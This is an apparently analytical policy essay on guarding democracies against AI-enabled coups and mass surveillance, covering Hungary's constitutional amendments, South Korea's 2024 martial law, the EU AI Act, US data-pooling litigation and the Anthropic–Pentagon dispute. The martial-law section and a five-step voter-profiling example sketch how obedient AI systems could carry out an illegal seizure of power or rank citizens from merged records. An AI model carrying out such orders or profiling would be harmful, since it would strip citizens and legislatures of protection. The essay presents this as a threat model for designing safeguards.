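The amendment also removed President Tamás Sulyok in a single sentence and set an age limit of 70 that ended the terms of four of the 15 constitutional judges. Human Rights Watch (2026) compared the age limit to the one Fidesz used in 2011 to force out senior judges. *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) defends the president's removal as an exceptional step towards restoring the rule of law, and notes that Fidesz had used constitutional provisions to end the terms of the Supreme Court's president and the data protection commissioner. European courts later ruled against Hungary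 in both cases, which makes them poor precedents.

Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, take a more persuasive position in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*. They agree that removing Sulyok could be justified, but object that the public had only five days to comment and that the government barely explained itself. They also criticise a new 12-year limit on serving in parliament, which falls mostly on the opposition. By Gizińska's count, 22 of the 52 Fidesz members will be unable to stand again.

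Fidesz's locks failed because Tisza won two-thirds of the seats. They would probably have held if Tisza had won only 54%, as it would have under a proportional system. In Poland, Donald Tusk's coalition won a majority in 2023 but not the three-fifths needed to override presidential vetoes, and two presidents aligned with the previous government have blocked much of the coalition's effort to reverse that government's changes to the courts.

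Tisza is now adding its own rules that are hard to undo. CMS's *Hungary's parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026) describes a new anti-corruption office with constitutional status, whose leaders need a two-thirds vote. Magyar has promised an entirely new constitution, which voters would have to approve, and the government is taking public comments on the procedure until 15 January 2027, according to Molnár's *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (2026). Tüske's *A Tisza hozzányúl a választási rendszerhez, korlátozná a hatalmat* (2026) reports that Tisza also plans a more proportional electoral law, which would make two-thirds majorities less likely. That law would matter more than any single hard-to-undo rule, because Tisza would be giving up the advantage that let both parties rewrite the constitution alone.

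A two-thirds rule is a more reliable safeguard in the United States than in Hungary. Neither US party has held two-thirds of both chambers since the Democrats did in 1965–67, so a measure needs votes from both parties to reach that threshold. Under Hungary's electoral system, the two-thirds didn't have to come from more than one party.

### How long constitutions last

*Magyar Péter* (Ancsy, September 2026) reports that Magyar aims to have a new constitution by 2030. If he succeeds, Orbán's will have lasted at most 18 years, which would be ordinary. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) estimates that half of the national constitutions adopted since 1789 last no more than about 19 years.

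Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tend to last longer when many groups took part in making them, when they are fairly detailed and when they are not too hard to amend. Where amendment is nearly impossible, people who want change may replace the whole document or ignore it. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, has lasted since 1949 with more than 60 amendments. The US Constitution is an exception. It has survived with very few amendments, partly because the Supreme Court has kept reinterpreting it.

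These are correlations, and stable countries may find it easier to keep any constitution. The study also measures how long a text stays in force, not whether rulers obey it. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, treats obedience as the deeper puzzle and asks how constitutional arrangements become entrenched against opposition at all, given that a powerful majority could disregard the text. The finding about amendment is a further reason not to lock technical detail into an AI rule.

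### Democracies that restrict their enemies

A democracy can also try to stop its opponents from winning the majority they would need to undo its protections. Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict those who use its freedoms to abolish it. Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who had fled to the United States, named it in a 1937 article, "Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights". He regarded fascism as a technique for taking power by exploiting free speech, free assembly and elections. He argued that democracies should respond with laws against subversive parties, private armies and political uniforms, even if these laws restricted some rights.

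Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, needed a two-thirds majority and passed by 444 votes to 94. The police had arrested many of the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the hall. The supermajority rule offered little protection once the government could decide who attended.

Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, was written to make its protections hard to undo. Most amendments need two-thirds of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. Article 79(3), the eternity clause, bars any amendment that would remove human dignity, democracy, the rule of law or the federal system. The Federal Constitutional Court can also ban a party that seeks to undermine the free democratic order. Only the Bundestag, the Bundesrat or the federal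 government can ask for a ban, and six of the eight judges hearing the case have to agree.

Germany's Constitutional Court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956, and has banned no party since. An attempt to ban the far-right NPD failed in 2003 because the security services had informants among its leaders. In 2017 the court found that the NPD wanted to abolish the democratic order, but refused to ban it because it was too weak to have any chance of succeeding. Parliament then created a milder penalty, the loss of state funding, which the court imposed on the renamed party in 2024.

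In December 2024 the Bundestag voted 600 to 69 to write the main features of Germany's constitutional court into the constitution, the Basic Law. These include its 16 judges, their single 12-year terms and the binding force of its rulings. Lawmakers had watched the governments of Hungary and Poland take over their constitutional courts, in Poland's case by ordinary legislation. If one chamber fails to elect a judge in time, the other may now do so, which prevents a party with just over a third of the seats from leaving posts empty. Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, had already won more than a third of the seats in Thuringia's state parliament that September. But the rule that judges need a two-thirds vote stayed in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority could change.

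The AfD is now the hard case for militant democracy. It won 20.8% of the national vote in February 2025. That May, the domestic intelligence agency classified it as a confirmed extremist organisation, then suspended the label when the party sued. Supporters of a ban argue that waiting until the party governs would be too late. Opponents reply that a ban would deprive about ten million voters of the party they chose, and that a failed application would let the party claim to be certified as democratic. Under the court's 2017 reasoning, a party may be too small to justify a ban, and by the time it is large enough, banning it may provoke intense political conflict.

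As a protection against AI-enabled coups, militant democracy's main defect is that it targets parties outside government. A governing party that controlled the Bundestag and the cabinet would never apply to ban itself, so only the state governments could do so, through the Bundesrat. The doctrine also gives the executive a respectable reason to watch the opposition. With AI, a security agency could monitor every member of a suspect party instead of a few leaders, so a country that relies on party bans needs strict rules on how officials gather evidence.

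### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's constitution protects against a sitting president by requiring him to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands it. The same rule was in force in May 1980, when soldiers under General Chun Doo-hwan occupied the Assembly building before members could meet to vote. After the president declared martial law in December 2024, members got into the building and voted to lift it.

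President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 pm on 3 December, and a military proclamation banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. By 1 am, 190 of the Assembly's 300 members had reached the chamber, some by climbing fences. All 190, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law. The cabinet lifted the decree at about 4:30 am.

Later testimony explained why the soldiers had not stopped them. A colonel responsible for Seoul's restricted airspace held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon phoned and ordered him to break down the doors and bring out the people inside, and that he did not carry out the order. Another colonel told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to the Assembly. Yoon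 disputed much of this testimony. The Constitutional Court nevertheless concluded that the Assembly could act so quickly because citizens had resisted and soldiers and police had carried out their orders passively.

The legal consequences took much longer. The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because most of his party stayed away. The second passed a week later with 204 votes, four more than it needed. On 3 January 2025 his security service physically prevented investigators from arresting him. The investigators arrested him on 15 January, when many guards stood aside. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office that April.

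Prosecutors could charge Yoon while he was still president because South Korea's constitution exempts insurrection and treason from presidential immunity. A court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026, and he has appealed. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for bypassing his cabinet, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using guards to resist arrest (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years for sending drones over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026).

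Now suppose that machines had carried out Yoon's orders.

| Step | What happened | With machines that obeyed the president |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the Assembly | An officer delayed the helicopters for about 40 minutes | Software clears the flight at once |
| Sealing the building | Members climbed fences and slipped past police | Cameras recognise members and drones block them |
| Emptying the chamber | Commanders did not carry out the order | Robots remove the members before the vote |
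| Ending martial law | The cabinet accepted the vote | The president can ignore a vote, if one takes place |
| Impeachment | Members of Yoon's party joined the opposition | The law still allows it, but members may be unable to meet |
| Arrest | Guards blocked it once, then stood aside | Guards never stand aside |
| Trial | Officers testified about his orders | Only logs remain, if anyone kept them |

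The steps that depended on delay would fail first. The vote came about two and a half hours after the announcement, and if troops had arrived 40 minutes earlier, they would have met far fewer members. The constitutional rules on impeachment and immunity would stay the same, but nobody could apply them until the members were free to meet.

Machines could also have made Yoon's attempt harder. His commanders hesitated in 2024, but many soldiers did go to the Assembly, and a few more obedient officers might have changed the outcome. Law-following AI, trained to refuse clearly illegal orders, would have refused to drag members out of the chamber, and every unit would have refused in the same way. The outcome would then have depended on who had set the machines' instructions months before, rather than on which officers happened to be on duty, so the protection has to be in force by the time those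 instructions are set.

A legislature could write the Korean rule into the machines' permissions. During an emergency, autonomous systems could operate in the capital for only a few hours unless the legislature voted to extend their authority. Blocking the vote would then disable the machines. The president's technicians could try to remove the limit, so someone outside the executive would have to hold the keys. Members should also be able to vote from elsewhere if troops surround the building, although someone could hack or cut the connection.

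### The EU's AI Act as an outside limit

A government can also bind itself through an organisation it doesn't control. The European Union's AI Act, which member states and the European Parliament adopted in 2024, is the strongest example for AI. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring, predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, and using biometric data to infer political opinions or religion. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally need prior approval from a court or independent authority.

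A single hostile government can't repeal the EU AI Act's bans. Repeal would require a proposal from the European Commission, a majority in the European Parliament, and the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. This protects the bans far better than Hungary's two-thirds rule would, because no single country's election can remove them. But the EU could still weaken other parts of the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk systems, although it left the existing bans in force.

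Enforcement is the weaker part. National authorities supervise most uses, including those by their own police. Companies that breach the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether and how much its public bodies can be fined. If a government fails to apply the Act, the Commission can bring a case against it in the EU's Court of Justice, but this takes years. The court can then impose heavy penalties. In 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring an earlier asylum ruling.

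Hungary also tested the facial recognition rules within weeks of the bans taking effect. In March 2025 parliament prohibited events such as the Budapest Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Lawyers argued that this breached the Act, and the Commission said it was examining the Hungarian law. No EU body had blocked the law by the June march, which a huge crowd attended anyway. Withholding EU funds had more effect. Fazekas and colleagues write that the 2026 amendments were meant partly to release funds frozen over the rule of law, but by then voters had already removed Orbán.

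The largest gap in the EU AI Act is national security. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company does the work. Member states insisted on this exemption, and the EU's treaties leave national security to each of them. The Act does apply if a police force uses the same system to investigate ordinary crime. But a government planning a coup could avoid the Act by assigning the system to its intelligence service.

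The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024 but hasn't ratified it, and the convention doesn't require countries to apply it to national security activities. Congress can also override a treaty with a later statute, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. A president who broke an international commitment would therefore face publicity and some diplomatic consequences, but courts could do little to enforce it.

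### Locking in the wrong rule

In March 1861 Congress tried to entrench slavery by approving the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any future amendment that let Congress abolish slavery in the states. It won two-thirds of the vote in both chambers, and several states ratified it before the Civil War made it moot. Those majorities reflected how many politicians wanted a compromise with slaveholders, and enslaved people had no vote.

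Making an AI law hard to undo could also make its mistakes hard to fix. Congress might ban AI agents from any role in arrests, and a later system might make fewer wrongful arrests than human officers. Or Congress might protect an AI watchdog so thoroughly that one party's appointees run it for a decade, as Fidesz's appointees did with watchdogs in Hungary. In either case, the protections would stop the next government from fixing the law.

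Under ordinary American statutes, a president's powers can be harder to repeal than the limits on them, because he will veto a bill that takes away his powers but not one that removes a limit. Congress can correct this imbalance by putting expiry dates on every new AI power it grants, as it did with parts of the Patriot Act, but not on the bans.

Lawmakers can help decide which bans should be permanent by asking whether they would want each one if their opponents were in office. Requiring a court order before an agency uses AI to profile a particular person passes this test, because either party could become the target. A list of approved vendors or a named group of commissioners does not pass. Congress could therefore make the court order requirement hard to remove while leaving the choice of technology, testing methods and staffing to ordinary law.

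## Would limits on pooling citizens' data pass and hold?

Limits on pooling data make it hard to compile a profile of someone, while a court order requirement governs what an agency may do with that profile. An AI system can sort millions of people with little effort only if someone has linked their tax, benefit, immigration, voting and commercial records, which American law mostly keeps separate. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has tried to link many of these records. People sued over the main attempts and often won, but usually after records had already been transferred.

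### From a voter roll to a file

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs a system called SAVE, which Congress created in 1986 to check the status of immigrants applying for public benefits. For decades it searched mainly immigration records, and it couldn't look anyone up by Social Security number. In 2025 DHS connected it to the Social Security Administration's records and let states check voters in bulk. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) explains how a query now works. In the example below, the first two steps are real and the others are hypothetical.

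1. A state uploads its voter roll, with names, birth dates and the last four digits of Social Security numbers.
2. DHS passes the list to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether each person it can match is a citizen, foreign-born or dead. It also gives DHS the full nine-digit number.
3. DHS uses that number to ask the tax authority for a voter's address and employer, and other agencies what benefits she receives.
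4. DHS buys phone location data from a broker. The data has no names in it, but one phone that was at a protest spends every night at her address.
5. An AI model reads the combined file and her public posts. It notes that she was at the protest and receives a disability payment that officials could review. It does the same for every other voter and ranks them.

The nine-digit number matters because names and birth dates are poor identifiers, and the full number can tell apart people who share both. If 1,000 people share a name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days, they form 499,500 pairs, and about 23 of those pairs would also share a birth date.

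AI lowers the cost of the last step, reading the files. If an analyst needed two hours per file, a state would need 5,000 analysts working for a year to cover five million voters. At a hypothetical ten cents a file, an AI model could do the same job for $500,000.

### The barriers Congress built

The Privacy Act of 1974 bars a federal agency from disclosing a person's record without their written consent, with about a dozen exceptions. The loosest exception covers any "routine use", which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose for which the record was collected. An agency can add a routine use by publishing a notice and taking comments for 30 days. Many notices let the agency send records to any law enforcement body if they suggest a violation of the law. Another exception lets officials share records within one agency if they need them for their work, and the Department of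 Homeland Security can count as one agency even though it includes the border police, the immigration service and the Secret Service.

The Act also bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which is close to the ban Slotkin wants for military AI. But the Act exempts authorised law enforcement activity and protects only citizens and permanent residents.

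The Privacy Act's remedies are also weak. In the early 2000s investigators compared the records of about 45,000 pilots in northern California with Social Security's disability files. They found that Stanmore Cooper had hidden his HIV infection from the aviation authority to keep his licence but had disclosed it to claim benefits. He admitted making a false statement and then sued the government for sharing his records. A trial judge agreed that the agencies had broken the Act, but Cooper's only harm was distress, and in FAA v. Cooper (2012) the Supreme Court held that the Act compensates only financial losses. Someone whom an AI system profiles and ranks may well have no financial loss to claim.

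In 1988 Congress added rules for computer matching, the automated comparison of two sets of records. Agencies that match records must sign a written agreement stating the purpose, the expected savings and when they will destroy the data. A board inside each agency must approve the agreement, which lapses after 18 months unless the agencies renew it. Before an agency cuts off someone's benefits because of a match, it must verify the result and give the person a chance to contest it. The rules cover only matches about benefits, debts to benefit programmes, and federal staff and payroll, so they would not apply to a match meant to identify protesters.

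Tax records have the strongest protection. In September 1972 Nixon's lawyer John Dean gave the tax commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of about 490 supporters of Nixon's opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters locked the list in a safe and did nothing. In 1976 Congress made tax returns confidential by default and listed the conditions under which the Internal Revenue Service may share them. An official who deliberately breaks the rule can go to prison for up to five years. The taxpayer can also sue the government for at least $1,000 per disclosure, unless the official misread the law in good faith.

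### The push to remove "silos"

In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to eliminate "information silos". They had to give officials chosen by him or by agency heads full access to unclassified records to look for waste, fraud and abuse, and drop internal guidance that hindered data sharing. Trump also claimed "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The Privacy Act still applied, so the disputes went to court.

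The first cases were about DOGE. In June 2025 the Supreme Court, with three justices dissenting, let its staff access Social Security records while a lawsuit continued, and gave almost no reasons. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its statements to the trial court, admitting that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the agency hadn't approved. One of them had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to search voter rolls for evidence to overturn election results in some states. The department had no evidence that the group received Social Security records. Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says* reports that the trial judge has since refused to drop her inquiry into whether DOGE defied her orders to stop using the data.

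The government clearly lost a second case, about the personnel records of tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. On 20 October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had broken the Privacy Act by disclosing the records to DOGE and by failing to keep them secure. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, quotes her finding that nothing in the record showed that modernising the agency was the reason for such sweeping access. Trujillo works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed the access. The ruling came 21 months after the access began, when many of the DOGE staff had already left the government. Cote hasn't decided on a remedy. The plaintiffs want her to order the deletion of any copies that DOGE staff still hold, according to Federal News Network's *OPM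 unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). A proposed class action over the same kind of access is going ahead in Washington, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*.

### Addresses, citizenship and voter rolls

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the IRS for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people it suspected of being in the country illegally. The tax code lets investigators of certain crimes obtain a taxpayer's address, but only if they first identify the taxpayer by name and address. The IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real postcode, and sent ICE 47,289 records before a judge stopped it in November 2025. An appeals court upheld the block on 8 September 2026. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities,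 court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the government complained the ruling hindered law enforcement, which Judge Cornelia Pillard called "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

ICE can still get some addresses from the IRS despite the ruling. In another group's case that February, the D.C. Circuit (2026) held that the IRS must hand over an address when it receives a valid request. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* quotes the court calling the text "crystal clear". The two decisions are compatible because the law allows requests about identified people and blocks bulk ones. In a separate case, a Massachusetts judge has also barred the sharing, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal*.

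The September decision may also deter officials. Pillard warns in CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* that the IRS is "on notice twice over" and that its staff face civil and criminal penalties for wilful disclosures. After that warning, officials would struggle to claim they had misread the law in good faith. If all 47,289 disclosures were unlawful, they would cost at least $47 million at $1,000 each.

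The citizenship check went the other way. By June 2026, when a trial judge struck down the enlarged SAVE system, states had run tens of millions of voter records through it. The appeals court refused to revive it, but on 25 September the Supreme Court let it restart while the appeal continues, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The majority relied on a 1996 immigration law that bars officials from restricting the sending of information about anyone's citizenship or immigration status to DHS, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. It thought this law probably overrides the Privacy Act and the secrecy of Social Security records, because officials would otherwise have to break one law or the other. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that the 1996 law restrains officials, whereas the limits on disclosure come from the privacy statutes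 themselves. The majority called that distinction illusory.

The check also makes mistakes. One plaintiff, a naturalised citizen registered to vote in Louisiana, showed that Social Security's records still didn't list her as a citizen, so she would probably have had to prove her citizenship again. If the system wrongly flagged one voter in a thousand, a check of ten million voters would wrongly flag 10,000 citizens. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that the administration is compiling lists of adult citizens in each state and can now use SAVE to do so.

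The Justice Department sought sensitive voter information from 30 states and the District of Columbia (CBS News, *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's effort to get Michigan's sensitive voter information*, 2026), and some states refused to hand over their voter rolls. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on these demands, and it denied the department Michigan's unredacted roll. The case could reach the Supreme Court (Harding, *Trump admin loses again in bid for Michigan voter rolls*, 2026). In October a trial judge struck down the department's whole plan to compare the rolls with immigration databases and press states to remove voters (CBS News, *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls*, 2026). Rivas, writing for an outlet aligned with the Democrats, reports that the ruling also stops the department from using rolls that states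 gave it voluntarily (*Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade*, 2026).

| Records | Who wanted them | Latest ruling | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security | DOGE | Supreme Court allowed access, June 2025 | Judge still examining whether DOGE defied earlier orders |
| Federal personnel files | DOGE | Access unlawful, October 2026 | Access withdrawn; remedy undecided |
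| Taxpayers' addresses | ICE | Block upheld, September 2026 | Bulk sharing blocked; valid individual requests allowed |
| Voters' citizenship | DHS and states | Supreme Court lifted the block, September 2026 | System available during the appeal |
| State voter rolls | Justice Department | Plan struck down, October 2026 | Department barred from running the programme |

The tax law held up best because its conditions are specific enough for a judge to check. The Privacy Act was weakest where another statute overrode it. A new limit on pooling would therefore have to name the 1996 immigration law and state which of the two prevails, even though this would lose Republican votes. Otherwise, the administration could describe almost any merged file as a citizenship check.

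### Buying what a warrant would require

None of these laws does much about data that the government buys. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. A 1986 statute also stops phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government. But it lets them pass many records to other businesses, and brokers can then sell the data to an agency. Several agencies have bought phone location data this way, reasoning that Carpenter doesn't apply to data anyone can buy. An agency that searches a broker's database without copying it may not create a record that the Privacy Act covers.

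The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data of this kind. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, with 123 Republicans and 96 Democrats in favour. The Biden administration opposed it, arguing that foreign spies and private companies could keep buying the same data. That is true, but a private company can't arrest anyone or stop their benefits. The Senate rejected a similar amendment that month by roughly two to one and never voted on the House bill.

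The purchase ban failed partly because House leaders had kept it out of the bill renewing Section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' messages from American internet companies. The House had passed that renewal five days earlier. Section 702 was about to expire, and the White House badly wanted it renewed. Once Congress had renewed it, the ban's sponsors had nothing left to bargain with.

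### Civil libertarians and the 2026 lapse

The House vote on data purchases came from an alliance between Democrats who care about civil liberties, such as Senator Ron Wyden, and libertarian Republicans, such as Representative Thomas Massie and Senator Rand Paul. The same alliance produced the tied 2024 vote on a warrant requirement, which 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats supported.

In 2026 it had its best opportunity yet, because Section 702 came up for renewal again. A procedural vote failed in the Senate on 5 June, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The defectors wanted changes to the law (Roll Call, *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote*, 2026). Six days later the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, far short of the two-thirds it needed. DeCamp's *House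 Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (2026), on the advocacy site Antiwar.com, quotes Massie telling Republican leaders to include a warrant requirement if they wanted his side's votes. Section 702 then expired for the first time since Congress created it in 2008. Officials consider it vital for preventing terrorist attacks and catching foreign spies (Tucker, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026).

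Democratic support collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who ran housing finance, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily, and much of the opposition had little to do with warrants. In April 2024, under Biden, 147 House Democrats voted to renew the power and 88 Republicans voted against it. In June 2026, under Trump, seven Democrats voted for the extension and 19 Republicans voted against it. The two bills differed, but probably not by enough to explain such a swing. Most members seem to trust surveillance when their own party runs it, and only a few dozen oppose it under presidents of both parties.

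The lapse also hurt the agencies less than it appeared to, because existing court orders let the collection continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In late November the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, wanted to renew the power before the new Congress met. Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms and said he had never felt so close to getting them.

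Blocking the renewal of an expiring power is much easier than passing a new limit, since either chamber can do it and the president has nothing to veto. The allies have shown they can block renewals. To pass a limit, they need party leaders, who listen to the intelligence committees, and they also disagree among themselves about whose data deserves protection. Senator Mike Lee, for example, has sponsored bills to require warrants, but he also sponsors a bill that would have states use SAVE to look for noncitizens on their voter rolls. A Republican can consistently want the FBI to get a warrant before reading a citizen's emails and see no problem with giving ICE a taxpayer's address.

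This division hurts broad privacy bills most. In 2025 Wyden and three other Democratic senators introduced a Privacy Act Modernization Act, which would narrow the routine use exception, cover more kinds of records and make it easier for victims to sue. It had no Republican sponsor, and because it was a response to DOGE, Republicans could treat it as an attack on Trump.

Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects the new majorities to take up surveillance, privacy law and DOGE's use of data. They could hold hearings and subpoena records without Trump's consent, but he could veto a modernised Privacy Act. If Himes and Warner fail to renew Section 702 in December, the new Congress will have about ten weeks before the collection has to stop. It could add a ban on buying data to the renewal. If all 56 Democrats backed the ban, they would need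 only four of the seven Republicans who defected in June. Warner's position shows, however, that some Democrats may not insist on it. If the ban passed with the renewal, Trump would have to accept it or lose a power that his officials value. The renewal is therefore a better vehicle than any separate privacy bill before 2029, although Republicans would probably refuse to include limits on SAVE or on immigration data.

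### Data the government never holds

Lawmakers can also remove a legal limit in an emergency. Census answers were confidential when the United States entered the Second World War, but in March 1942 Congress suspended that protection for war purposes. In 2007 the researchers Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found that in 1943 the Census Bureau had given the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. This was legal at the time, so those people would have been protected only if the bureau had not had the list.

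Congress can stop the government from compiling a list of citizens, as its limits on gun records show. A 1986 law bars the federal government from building a national registry of gun owners. When someone passes a gun purchase check, the FBI has to destroy their identifying details within 24 hours. The federal firearms bureau keeps records from closed dealers as images that staff can't search by a buyer's name. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the bureau had violated a spending ban by merging some dealers' records on a single server. The bureau deleted those records.

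The limits on gun records have lasted for decades because gun owners have a powerful lobby and, unlike most people affected by surveillance, know that a registry would include them. Still, the gun rules are the best argument to put to Republicans who doubt the need for data limits. The mechanisms (a short deletion deadline, a ban on searching by name and an outside auditor) would work just as well for protest footage or location data.

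Deletion works only if it happens before anyone copies the data. Cote can order former DOGE staff to delete what they took, but she would have to rely largely on their word that they had done so. An AI model trained on merged records may also retain some of their information after the records are deleted. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy models they trained on improperly obtained data, and Congress could require the same of agencies.

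If states hold the records, a president who wants all of them has to get them from 50 separate governments. Michigan has so far kept its unredacted voter roll from the federal government by refusing to hand it over. But many states willingly uploaded their rolls to the federal SAVE system, so this protects only people whose state officials resist. The federal government can also use funding to pressure the states that do. In 2025 the Agriculture Department demanded detailed records about people on food aid and threatened the funding of states that refused, until a judge blocked it that October.

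These measures are harder to undo than a privacy rule because a president who repealed them would still have to collect the data from scratch. They are also less flexible, since an agency that deletes records after 30 days can't use them to investigate a fraud reported after 60.

### The case for linking records

The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2024 that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud. Better matching of citizens' files would catch some of it. In one trial, the Treasury checked payments against Social Security's full list of deaths and prevented or recovered more than $31 million in five months. That is a tiny share of the estimated total, but the check cost little and needed only that one list. Matching citizens' files would miss much fraud, such as overbilling by contractors.

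Security and convenience are also good reasons to pool data. Before the attacks of September 2001, the CIA knew that two of the future hijackers had links to al-Qaeda and that at least one had a US visa, but it didn't make sure the FBI knew. People who lose a job often have to prove the same facts to several agencies, and some give up before they get help.

Sharing data can also cost the government money. In the IRS case, 115 members of Congress (2026) argued that tax secrecy exists partly to encourage people to pay. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning think tank, estimated that undocumented immigrants paid about $59 billion in federal taxes in 2022. If enough of them stopped filing because ICE might get their addresses, the loss could easily exceed what the Treasury recovered from payments to the dead.

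Estonia gets most of the benefits of sharing data without a central file. Its agencies keep their own databases and send each other specific queries over a secure network called X-Road, which logs each exchange. Residents can see online which agencies have looked at many of their records. A hostile government could still send millions of queries, but its targets could see them in the logs. American agencies could check eligibility in the same way, by getting a yes-or-no answer from the Social Security Administration instead of a full Social Security number. The enlarged SAVE system already gives states little more than that, so states would still get their answers if DHS stopped keeping the full numbers.

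## Can AI companies be required to refuse unlawful government uses?

An agency that has pooled citizens' records still needs an AI model to analyze them, and private companies build most of the capable ones. Suppose an agency asks a company to help it profile everyone who attended a protest. A right to refuse would let the company decline, while a duty to refuse would make it liable if it agreed. Protection from retaliation would stop the government from damaging the company's other business for refusing.

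American AI companies already largely have the right to refuse unlawful government uses, since the government can rarely force anyone to sell to it. No federal statute specifically requires them to refuse. It is unclear whether they are protected from retaliation if they do, because two federal courts have ruled in opposite directions in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

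American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms for the Pentagon's use allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a promise to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

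Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. His objection on weapons was practical, since he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human control. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon AI contract.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a status Congress created to keep sabotaged equipment out of government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on wartime supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. This second threat implied that the government needed Claude, which conflicted with treating it as a security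 risk.

Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that the two sides were "very close" to an agreed text. Later that day Anthropic received two letters designating it a supply-chain risk, each under a different statute.

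### Two statutes and two results

Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that Anthropic had to bring two cases because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 statute to go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense legislation after a 2010 Senate report | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
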